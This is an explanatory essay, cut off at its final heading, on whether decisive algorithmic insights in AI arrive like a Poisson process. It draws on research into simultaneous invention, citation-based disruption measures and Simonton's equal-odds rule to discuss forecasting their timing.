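# Can the arrival of decisive algorithmic insights in AI be modeled statistically?

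## Algorithmic insights and the mathematics of random arrivals

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for two main reasons: developers spend more computing power (compute) on them, and researchers find better methods for using it. Growth in compute is fairly easy to measure, but progress in methods is harder to measure because it starts with ideas, a few of which matter far more than the rest, and their dates look irregular. Economists, statisticians and sociologists of science have long asked whether discoveries arrive at random, like calls at a telephone exchange, or follow predictably from the effort put into finding them. The question now matters for forecasting how fast AI will advance.

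*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) defines algorithmic progress as the development of increasingly efficient algorithms. An algorithmic insight is a step in that progress, a new idea about method that lets an AI system do more with the same compute and data. Its gain is commonly measured by the compute it saves, so a method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured gains this way in small language models, changing one component at a time. Most changes gained less than 2×. Replacing the LSTM, which reads a text one word after another, with the Transformer, which relates all the words of a passage to each other at once, gained about 77× at the scale of 2017's training runs.

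An insight is decisive when it is large enough to change what the whole field works on. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, started the era of deep learning, in which researchers train neural networks with many layers. The Transformer, from 2017, became the basis of today's large language models. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 7.2 million computer-science papers by measuring how unevenly attention was spread across keywords, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The figure stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Because it did not change after AlexNet, the result suggests that AlexNet was decisive for vision and neural-network researchers but not yet for computer science as a whole.

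A later, borderline case is the Chinchilla scaling rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Under this rule, a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, whereas earlier advice had favored larger models and less data. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the correction at 3.7× by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the older advice. The rule changed how people sized their models but left the Transformer itself unchanged, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as decisive.

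Forecasters care when the next decisive insight will come because present methods may not be enough. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* doubts that scaling up today's recipe would by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. It considers paradigm shifts hard to predict but says they should not be ignored. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists such shifts among four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more scaling, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. The timing also matters for policy, because governments that regulate AI by tracking large stocks of chips lose some control whenever an insight cuts the compute that a dangerous capability needs. For any of these purposes, planners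 need to know the spread of possible dates as well as the average.

### The Poisson process

The simplest model of irregular arrivals is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a given average rate. That rate, the arrival rate, is the expected number of events per unit of time, written λ. Ma (2026), in *Poisson Processes*, gives a definition that starts from very short intervals. In an interval of tiny length *h*, the chance of one event is about λ*h*, the chance of two or more is negligible, and whatever happens in one interval has no bearing on any other. From these assumptions it follows that the chance of exactly *k* events in a period of length *t* is

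$$P(k \text{ events}) = \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k}{k!}$$

The waiting-time formula is the case *k* = 0. The wait for the next event exceeds *t* exactly when no event falls within *t*, so

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the mean wait is 1/λ.

If decisive insights arrive at a rate of λ = 0.2 a year, close to the three breakthroughs in 14 years that Lu and colleagues count, the mean wait is 5 years. The chance that no insight comes in the next 5 years is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Half of all waits end within 3.5 years. The central 80% interval for the next arrival runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 years, and even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly would still face this much uncertainty.

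The waiting times are also memoryless. If five years have passed without an event, the chance of waiting at least another *s* years is $e^{-\lambda(5+s)}/e^{-5\lambda} = e^{-\lambda s}$, the same as at the start. Ma illustrates this with batteries. If their lifetimes followed this law, a used battery that still worked would be as good as a new one. If AI insights arrived this way, a decade without one would not make the next more likely to come soon.

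Poisson processes can also be combined and split, which makes the model convenient for research. If 50 teams search independently and each has a rate of 0.004 discoveries a year, the field as a whole has a rate of 0.2, and each team has a 2% chance of making the next discovery. Losing any one team therefore barely changes the expected date. If insights of all sizes arrive at 4 a year, and each has an independent 1-in-20 chance of being decisive, then decisive insights form a Poisson process with a rate of 0.2 a year. Both results require independence, which is a strong assumption for teams that read the same papers and hire from one another.

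### Random dates and predictable rates

In this model, the dates of discoveries are random, but the rate can be a known function of something else, such as spending. Lu and colleagues describe the standard economic theory of innovation-driven growth, due to Aghion and Howitt, as one in which technical advances arrive by chance at a rate that depends on spending on research and development. A government could in principle know exactly how much faster discoveries would come if it doubled the budget, and still be unable to predict the year of the next one.

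A changing rate requires only a small extension of the mathematics. Ma replaces the constant λ with a function λ(*t*), and the expected number of events in a period becomes the area under that function. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2 a year and doubles every five years because effort is growing. Compared with a constant rate of 0.2, the expected number of insights in the first five years rises from 1 to 1.44, and the chance of none falls from 37% to 24%. The 80% interval for the next arrival shrinks from 0.5–11.5 years to about 0.5–6.9 years. Accounting for the trend therefore makes long waits much less likely but barely changes the lower end of the interval.

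Random arrivals look smoother as their number grows. A Poisson count with mean *m* has a standard deviation of √*m*, so 20 small improvements a year bring 100 in five years, give or take 10, which looks like a smooth trend, while 0.2 a year bring one, give or take one. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this point in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and past progress, and replace its smooth growth with separate improvements at random times. As the improvements become smaller and more frequent, the random date on which the system reaches any given level converges to the date the smooth equation gives. When improvements are large and rare, the equation for the average rate of progress stays the same, but the dates vary widely. A smooth efficiency curve is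 therefore weak evidence that decisive insights are predictable.

### The choice of clock

A forecaster can measure the arrival rate of insights per calendar year, per researcher-year, or per unit of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the field makes one decisive insight per 10,000 researcher-years. Doubling the number of researchers from 2,000 to 4,000 would then raise the calendar rate from 0.2 to 0.4 insights a year, while the rate per researcher-year stayed the same. Two forecasters who agree about the past can therefore disagree about the future, if one expects the calendar rate to stay constant and the other expects the rate per researcher-year to stay constant while the number of researchers grows.

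The choice of clock can change a forecast substantially. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 by treating its development as a long series of trials that had all failed so far. He was forecasting AGI rather than an insight, but the same choice arises. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes three versions of his forecast. His central estimate was 4% when one trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system.

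Much of the difference arises because compute trials are counted in percentage steps. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1× a year in the compute budgets of notable models, which gives about 140 compute trials per calendar year. If spending stalled, there would be no new compute trials, though calendar time would keep passing. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that compute, more than time, may explain most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency (the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance). If they are right, a forecast based on the calendar works only as long as budgets keep growing at their old rate.

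### Clusters

In a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Poisson process* show. This can be tested by dividing a long record into decades. If the variance of the counts exceeds their mean, the record is overdispersed. In *Long Waves*, a review of research on whether major innovations come in clusters, Silverberg (2003) points out that the correct benchmark for "no clustering" is a Poisson process, with either a constant or a changing rate. He adds that many researchers did not realize this, and that the mistake invalidated a 1986 study by Kleinknecht and Solomou, which used tests designed for normally distributed data.

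Overdispersion can arise when the rate of insights changes over time. If a coin flip sets each decade's rate at either 0.1 or 0.3 insights a year, the average count is still 2 per decade, but the variance is 3, because the changes in the rate add to the ordinary chance variation. Outside events such as a funding boom could change the rate. So could contagion, in which one insight opens the way to others. Lu and colleagues find that the share of new ideas in computer-science abstracts jumps after each breakthrough and then decays, which fits contagion. Decade counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. Silverberg describes a standard remedy, the negative binomial model, which adds random clustering to the Poisson model without explaining its cause.

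Acceleration is hard to detect in a short record. Li and colleagues calculate how many arrivals an observer needs before the gaps between them can distinguish a constant rate from an accelerating one. They assume the observer already knows the starting rate and the exact size of the acceleration, which makes the task easier. If each arrival raises the rate by 10%, their approximate formula shows that the observer needs about 15 arrivals for a 5% chance of error in either direction. At a steady 0.2 arrivals a year, 15 arrivals take 75 years on average.

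### Three sources of uncertainty

The interval of 0.5 to 11.5 years reflects only the randomness of the arrival dates. More data would not narrow it, because it would remain even if the rate were exactly right.

Uncertainty about the rate widens the forecast interval for the next insight. Suppose the figure of 0.2 a year rests on three arrivals in 15 years, and the forecaster began with no opinion even about the rate's order of magnitude. The 80% range for λ is then roughly 0.07 to 0.35 a year. Averaging over the possible rates stretches the 80% interval for the next arrival to about 0.5–17 years and raises the mean wait from 5 years to 7.5, because low rates imply very long waits. When the rate is unknown, a long wait is also evidence that the rate is low. If the true rate is either 0.1 or 0.3 and both seem equally likely at first, a decade with no insight raises the probability of the lower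 rate from 50% to 88%, even though the arrival process itself is memoryless.

Li and colleagues compare the effects of chance and of uncertainty about the parameters in a model where every improvement speeds up the search for the next one, so that progress becomes infinite at a finite date. They present the model as mathematics, not as a forecast of AI. When they fix all the parameters and let each improvement double the system's capability, the remaining time has a 90% range of about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current mean wait for an improvement. That relative range stays the same however close the date comes. Chance rarely produces extremely long waits, but uncertainty about the strength of the feedback can make the expected wait infinite. This happens if the feedback might be only just strong enough to run away, because the probability of a long delay then falls very slowly as the delay gets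 longer, even though the runaway is certain to happen eventually.

Uncertainty about which model is right is the hardest kind to quantify. In Li and colleagues' model, each success makes the next one come sooner. Lu and colleagues argue nearly the reverse, that a big breakthrough draws so many people into one approach that it uses up the variety of ideas from which a successor would come. Three dated breakthroughs cannot settle which of them is right. Lu and colleagues have far more data, but it consists of words in abstracts, and they concede that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about language models. Davidson handled uncertainty about which of three clocks to use by giving each a third of the weight. That is sensible if one of the three is right, but it does not help if the right clock is a fourth.

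### What counts as one event

All of these formulas require a list of dated events, which someone has to compile. Silverberg found no obvious objective way to do this for technology in general. Researchers mostly relied on expert opinion, the dates were often controversial, and a simple annual count gave minor and major entries the same weight.

AI has the same problem, and a numerical cutoff does not solve it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy performance target and 29× at a harder one, because the gap widens with scale. A rule that counted only gains above 10× would include or exclude the Transformer depending on the target. Lu and colleagues instead define a new idea as a noun that appears for the first time in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. They also count large language models as a separate breakthrough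 from the Transformer, the architecture those models use. Merging the two would leave two events instead of three and make the mean wait 50% longer.

The definition of an insight affects the shape of the forecast as well as the rate. Li and colleagues note that if one "idea" consists of several stages, each with its own random wait, the total wait no longer follows the Poisson law. Suppose a decisive insight needs three stages in sequence, each taking 20 months on average. The mean wait is still 5 years, but the 80% interval narrows to about 1.8–8.9 years. The process is also no longer memoryless, so a long quiet spell makes the next insight more likely, because some stages are probably already complete.

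Verification also makes insights harder to count. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, which, according to Li and colleagues, fell into 372 families of related results. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. An observer could have counted 722, 719 or 372 events, and none of these is the number of results that will turn out to matter. Papers on AI methods pose the same problem, and a method's value becomes clear only when other people build on it. Lu and colleagues report that neither citation patterns nor peer reviews reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle. Lists of decisive insights are therefore made in hindsight and are probably least complete for the most recent years. The latest gap on such a list can look like a slowdown because nobody has yet recognized the insight that ended it.

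## Simultaneous invention: what independent discoveries say about timing

The Poisson model implies that a field with many equally good teams can lose one of them with hardly any delay to its discoveries. The most direct evidence that rivals can replace one another comes from multiples, discoveries that two or more people or teams make independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each worked out evolution by natural selection. If most important ideas have a second discoverer close behind, the date of a discovery depends more on the state of the field than on who works in it.

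### The collections

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of multiples, discoveries made independently more than once, in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. According to AcaWiki's summary, the paper lists 148 of them and concludes that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in 1961 and drew the stronger conclusion, in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once need special explanation. The psychologist Dean Simonton made the largest collection, with 1,434 cases from 1350 to 1990, which took a decade of manual searching according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025).

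None of these collections gives a rate of independent discovery. As Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list of multiples shows that two people can have the same idea, but without a list of all ideas it can't show how often they do.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter tried to estimate what share of major inventions had rival inventors. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 listed on a Wikipedia timeline and looked for parallel efforts on each. He found them for 105 (55%), counting workable descriptions and serious failed attempts. For 72 (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The share hardly changed over the period or between fields. Potter tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanized rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after getting hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he concedes that he often had to guess who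 knew what. His list also includes only inventions that turned out to matter, so the 38% applies to something like decisive insights, not to ideas in general.

### How many people find the same idea

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of these collections in 1963. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and takes hold of one apple at random. The apples are the ideas that current knowledge has put within reach, and the people are researchers. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the chance that an apple has exactly *k* hands on it is very nearly

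$$P(k \text{ finders}) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

This is the same Poisson count, made per idea instead of per stretch of time. In Price's example μ is 1, so about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three.

Simonton developed the model from 1978 onward and used it to argue that multiples arise by chance. If many researchers each have a small probability of finding a given idea, they will produce a Poisson pattern of doubles and triples even if nothing about the times made the idea ripe. The model also includes findable ideas that nobody found, which historians cannot list. With a mean of one discovery per idea, these make up 37% of all findable ideas. Simonton concluded that scientists miss many of the discoveries open to them, which is nearly the opposite of what Ogburn and Thomas took multiples to show.

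Merton's tally allows a check on the model. It has 179 doubles, 51 triples, 17 quadruples and 6 quintuples, which leaves 11 cases with six or more finders. In a Poisson distribution, each pair of neighboring classes gives its own estimate of the mean:

$$\mu = (k+1)\,\frac{N_{k+1}}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of ideas with *k* finders. Doubles and triples give 3 × 51/179 = 0.85. Triples and quadruples give 1.33, and quadruples and quintuples give 1.76. If one mean governed all ideas, the three estimates should agree to within chance, but they climb. The last estimate rests on only six quintuples, so the climb alone would not sink the model. The 11 cases at the far end do: Price's version, with 1,000 ideas and a mean of 1, leads one to expect 0.6 of them.

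| Independent finders | Merton's count | Poisson, 1,000 ideas, mean 1 | Two kinds of idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 11 |

The last column comes from a slightly richer model, with 1,360 ordinary ideas that average 0.72 finders each and 50 prominent ideas that average 4. Four adjustable numbers can easily match five counts, so the fit is no evidence that ideas come in exactly two kinds. But the model illustrates how a long tail appears when some ideas are much easier to find, or attract many more searchers, than others. In this example, about 660 of the ordinary ideas go unfound but only about one of the prominent ones does, so Simonton's conclusion could be right about most ideas while Merton's is right about the important ones.

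In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different alternative, negative contagion, in which each discovery lowers the chance of another because the remaining searchers hear of it and stop. This must happen to some extent, since few people knowingly spend years on a solved problem. In its simplest form, though, negative contagion shortens the tail and would make the estimates of μ fall from class to class, whereas in Merton's data they rise. Explaining the data therefore also requires some variation between ideas.

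All these models are weakest at estimating how many ideas nobody finds. The three estimates of μ from Merton's tally imply that 43%, 26% or 17% of findable ideas went unfound. Simulations suggest that more data of the same kind is unlikely to narrow this range. Six versions of the chance model, which differ in whether researchers hear of each other's successes and failures and whether some ideas are easier than others, produce the same distribution of doubles, triples and so on, but different numbers of unfound ideas.

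### Forty million papers

All of this rests on a few hundred cases that historians happened to notice. Li, Lin and Wu instead used a citation measure to look for cases among more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020.

Their measure is the disruption index. For a given paper, it takes the later papers that cite it but none of its references ($N_i$), those that cite both it and its references ($N_j$), and those that cite only the references ($N_k$):

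$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later researchers cite the new paper and no longer cite the work it built on. Li, Lin and Wu argue that such a paper mainly displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. In support, they found that among the top 2% of papers by the index, 62% shared a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% of papers paired at random.

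The study then used displacement to detect multiples, counting papers as the same discovery if each displaced the same earlier work. It selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. It compared the sizes of these groups with those in three other sources: Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, and 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Two structures in the archive counted as the same discovery if their proteins were more than 50% similar. All four datasets had a long tail that a Poisson curve could not fit. A power law, under which the number of multiples falls much more slowly as the number of finders grows, fitted better.

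The long tail is the better-supported part of this result because it appears in four datasets with different flaws. The paper's larger claim, that breakthroughs come as multiples rather than singly, is less secure. The paper reports 624 multiples from the citation data. Even at four papers each, these would account for only a fifth of the 12,564 breakthrough papers. A shared reference also doesn't show that two papers appeared close together in time or that their authors worked independently. For example, the paper treats Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having found the structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work before he and Crick completed their model.

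The index can also miss true twin discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) examines the J/ψ particle, which two teams announced on the same day in November 1974. The two papers cited each other, so almost everyone who later cited one was also citing a reference of the other. This lowered one paper's index from 0.80 to −0.64, moving it from the top 1% of papers to the very bottom.

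Kim and Ahn's group built an alternative that places each paper in a mathematical space according to the work that came after it, then looks for the closest pairs from the same year. Kim and colleagues read 80 highly cited physics papers that this method flagged and found that 64 were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, however, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which left 34 independent discoveries.

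The gap is worse for AI. Li, Lin and Wu excluded conference papers, and most machine-learning researchers publish at conferences. But they calculated the index for *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, because scientists in a survey had nominated it as a breakthrough. It scored 0.03, far below the cutoff of 0.2. Because the index misses the clearest decisive insight in the field, it cannot be used to determine whether decisive insights in AI tend to have twins.

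### How often rivals get there first

Another approach is to estimate how often ordinary research projects lose priority. Clancy gathers several such estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63% had lost priority on a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% had already lost it on their current project. If the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the risk per project was about 2.5%.

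The best data come from structural biology. Researchers normally deposit a protein's shape in the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and the deposit stays confidential until publication. This let Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see finished work by teams that did not know about each other, across almost the whole field from 1999 to 2017. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Estimates from patents are far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the successful applications from roughly the same period.

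These figures don't necessarily conflict with Potter's 38%, because they describe different populations. Clancy finds several signs that important problems attract more rivals. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations within five years, against 17 for the rest. The exception is an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for such an idea, and if the only person pursuing it gives up, its discovery may take a long time. Potter doubts that this matters much, because his list includes inventions of that type and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate the two types.

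### From multiples to dates

The frequency of twins can be turned into an estimate of delay. Suppose that the rest of the field would find an idea at a rate of *r* per year, and that news of the first discovery takes *w* years to reach the other searchers. The chance that someone else finds it independently before hearing the news is

$$P(\text{twin}) = 1 - e^{-rw}$$

and if the first finder had never existed, the idea would have arrived 1/*r* years later on average.

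With a news delay of one year, Hill and Stein's 2.9% gives a rate of about 0.03 a year and an average delay of 34 years. Clancy makes essentially the same calculation and finds that at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he considers plausible for an important paper, the chance is 12%. Potter's 38% implies that losing one inventor would cause a shorter average delay, about four years if his inventors typically had two years before they heard of each other and about ten if they had five. These estimates depend as much on the news delay as on the count of twins, and nobody has measured the news delay for most historical inventions.

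Secret discoveries occasionally show how long an idea would be delayed without its first discoverer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the same method in 1977 without knowing of his work, so the public got it four years later than if Cocks had published it in 1973.

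Larger separations had more serious effects. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialties during the Cold War. Clancy recounts that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on it. Divergence on this scale would be hard to explain if many people were ready to discover every idea independently. Clancy thinks the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the branches are not.

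A high rate of rediscovery makes the final step to an insight predictable, but the earlier steps remain as uncertain as they were. Suppose an insight becomes findable once certain preconditions are in place, such as faster chips or an earlier result, and 50 teams then each have a 4% annual rate of finding it. The combined rate is 2 a year, so the average wait is six months and the 80% interval runs from about three weeks to 14 months. A forecaster who knew when the preconditions would be met could date the insight to within about a year, but Ogburn and Thomas thought nobody could know when that would be.

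Adding searchers then has diminishing returns. In the example, doubling the field to 100 teams brings the insight forward by only three months. Across many ideas, raising the average number of finders per idea from 1 to 2 raises the share found from 63% to 86%, so twice the effort yields 37% more discoveries.

Merton saw value in duplicated research. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he warned that a funder who gives only one grant per problem, to avoid paying twice, may end up with no solution at all. Duplicate discoveries also help an idea get noticed, since a published result is sometimes overlooked until somebody finds it again. He wanted to know the number of independent attempts beyond which one more would hardly raise the chance of success, but admitted he was far from being able to calculate it. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*,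 Lemley describes the theory that fear of losing a race makes inventors work faster, and finds support for it in the history of major inventions, though that support is far from uniform.

### Inevitability and shared knowledge

Several people finding the same idea independently does not show that someone was bound to find it. Merton himself wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had barely begun to identify. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If five of six searchers succeeded, that would suggest the idea was nearly certain to arrive within the period, while five of 5,000 would suggest that each attempt was unlikely to succeed and that the field found the idea because so many people tried. With only 100 people in that field, the same idea might have taken decades to arrive.

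Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), an essay in a newsletter on the history and philosophy of science, argues that researchers may work independently of each other but still depend on the same body of accepted knowledge. People who learned the same theories and use the same instruments are likely to reach the same next result, even if a quite different line of research that nobody pursued would have served just as well. On this view, multiple discoveries are neutral evidence on whether a result was inevitable. They fit both a history in which the result had to come and one in which a series of accidents had led scientists to a point where it was the obvious next step.

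The objection matters less for timing. A forecaster needs to know only whether the field as it exists will soon produce the idea, not whether physics could have developed without quarks. But shared knowledge still matters because it means that different laboratories' chances of success are not independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an idea is ripe this year, and that if it is, each of two laboratories has a 50% chance of finding it. Each laboratory then has a 10% chance overall. If their chances were independent, both would succeed 1% of the time and at least one would succeed 19% of the time. Because both depend on the idea being ripe, both succeed 5% of the time and at least one succeeds only 15% of the time. In this example, dependence makes simultaneous discovery five times as common but makes discovery less likely overall. A forecaster who took frequent simultaneous discoveries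 as a sign of many independent attempts would therefore be too optimistic.

### Multiples in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have often made the same discovery independently. Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, in a 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new data, in December 2013, and a DeepMind team led by Danilo Rezende posted nearly the same method a month later. In September and October 2022, three groups independently released versions of flow matching, a technique for training image generators.

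Other groups were working on similar ideas at around the time of even the decisive insights. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were winning image-recognition contests with deep networks trained on graphics chips. A month before the Transformer, a Facebook team published a translation model that also avoided reading word by word, though it relied on convolutions (filters that slide along the text) and used attention only as a supplement. In Potter's terms, AlexNet was a multiple success, and the Transformer had at least one serious parallel effort. This suggests that without AlexNet, the field would have had something similar within a year or so. It is less clear when somebody else would have built a network on attention alone.

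These are anecdotes, open to Clancy's objection about lists, and even a systematic count would be hard to interpret. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) covers 36,113 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Huang notes that preprints spread ideas through the field within months. A group that had the same idea independently may therefore read and cite the first paper before publishing, which makes its own discovery look like a follow-up.

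The formula for twins shows how strong this effect could be. If rivals are on average two years behind, a rate of 0.5 a year, 39% of discoveries will have a twin when news takes a year to spread, but only 4% will when it takes a month. A low count of multiples in a field with fast preprints is therefore weak evidence of how long the field would have waited without the first finder. When companies keep a method secret, competitors have to find it again themselves, so secrecy should make multiples more common but also harder for outsiders to count.

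### The twin results of 2026

Two recent cases come from the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Mathematicians had sought a proof of this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and it was one of a run of AI proofs that year. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

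Neither is an algorithmic insight in AI, but both bear on how discoveries by rival laboratories are related in time. If proofs of VP ≠ VNP arrived at a constant rate of about one per 47 years, the chance that a second team would independently finish within a day of the first would be about 1 in 17,000. Either the rate had risen enormously by late 2026 or the two releases were connected. A higher rate is plausible, because both companies had recently trained much stronger models and the problem was famous. In that case, the proof had to wait for sufficiently capable models, and compute would predict the timing of this kind of discovery better than elapsed time.

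The second explanation is also plausible, and both could be true. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a rival publishes, so two releases on one day could follow discoveries made weeks apart. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the announcement date tells us even less about when they were discovered, because the companies agreed on a joint announcement.

The two laboratories search separately, in that a mathematician at one may not know what a model at the other is doing, but they are not fully independent. They compete for the same researchers, some of whom have worked at both, train models on much of the same published literature, and follow each other's results closely. They therefore draw on nearly identical background knowledge, and their compute budgets have grown together, as in the two-laboratory example above. Treating them as independent sources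 of insight would overstate how much a forecast gains from having both, and closing one would probably delay results like these by less than its share of the research would suggest.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two companies in the cryptographic case found the same weakness, because neither named the algorithms or released its methods. If the weakness was the same, the case is a double like Bell and Gray's telephone. If they found different ones, these are two separate discoveries that happened to come from similar machines at about the same time, and they should count as two arrivals. The VP ≠ VNP proofs settle the same question, so they should count as one.

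## The equal-odds rule: do breakthroughs follow from the number of attempts

Decisive insights are so rare that there are only a handful to count, but attempts are far more common. If every attempt has about the same chance of becoming a major success, a forecaster can multiply the number of attempts by that chance to get an arrival rate. Dean Simonton, the psychologist who collected the 1,434 multiples, has argued for decades that attempts do have about the same chance, which he calls the equal-odds rule.

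### The rule and its evidence

Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as

$$H = \rho T + u$$

where *T* is the number of works a person produces, *H* is the number of major ones, ρ is the average share of works that become major (the hit ratio), and *u* is the amount by which the person beats or misses that average. With a hit ratio of 2%, a scientist who writes 50 papers can expect one major paper, and one who writes 200 can expect four. The rule also requires that a person's own hit ratio, *H*/*T*, have no relation to how much they produce. If the most prolific scientists also had the best ratios, extra output would go with more than proportional success.

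Nearly two centuries ago, the Belgian sociologist Adolphe Quetelet noticed how closely creative success follows output (Scott H. Young, 2023). Simonton found the same in the careers of artists and scientists. When he compared major and minor works by age, the two curves had nearly the same shape, and people produced most of their masterpieces in the same years as most of their forgotten work. The share of works that were hits went up and down within a career but showed no trend.

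He explains this in *Scientific Creativity* by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones. A creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising, so he multiplies the three scores. An idea that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets only 0.41 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Very few combinations score high, and a scientist who wants more of those has to accept proportionately more failures.

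Simonton has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people create by trial and error among ideas in their own heads, which he called thought trials. Simonton applied the theory to finished works instead because they are easier to count, but in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) he calls that step misleading. A machine-learning team may run hundreds of experiments for each paper, and a company may run thousands and publish nothing, so the number of papers can be a poor measure of the number of attempts, and AI agents that run trials in bulk make it a worse one.

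Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons active between 1965 and 1979. The number of papers a surgeon published correlated at 0.86 with the number that were cited at least once. Some of that is arithmetic, since the total includes the cited papers, and one citation is a low bar for success. The correlation between number of papers and total citations was 0.61. A straight line with its slope fixed at the sample's average hit ratio predicted the data better than a line with a free slope and intercept, which favors the rule.

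But the surgeons' personal ratios differed by more than chance would explain. A Poisson model that gave everyone the same ratio did much worse than one that gave each surgeon a separate ratio. For cited papers, the gap in predictive score was 52, with a standard error of 16. The gap was far larger for total citations, but citations come in bunches and probably wouldn't fit a simple Poisson model anyway. Elsberg was on an earlier list of the ten most creative surgeons, but he ranked 42nd of the 50 when Forthmann and Dumas compared his citations with his output. Gregor Mendel is the opposite case, with only eight published papers according to Hambrick's (1998) summary of Simonton's career model.

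So the rule describes an average, and people vary a good deal around it. Forthmann and Dumas acknowledge that fifty people chosen for their eminence are a weak sample for a general law. A laboratory experiment, *Not Quite Equal Odds*, found that the link between the quantity and quality of people's ideas also varied with how open they were to new experience.

### Huber's inventors

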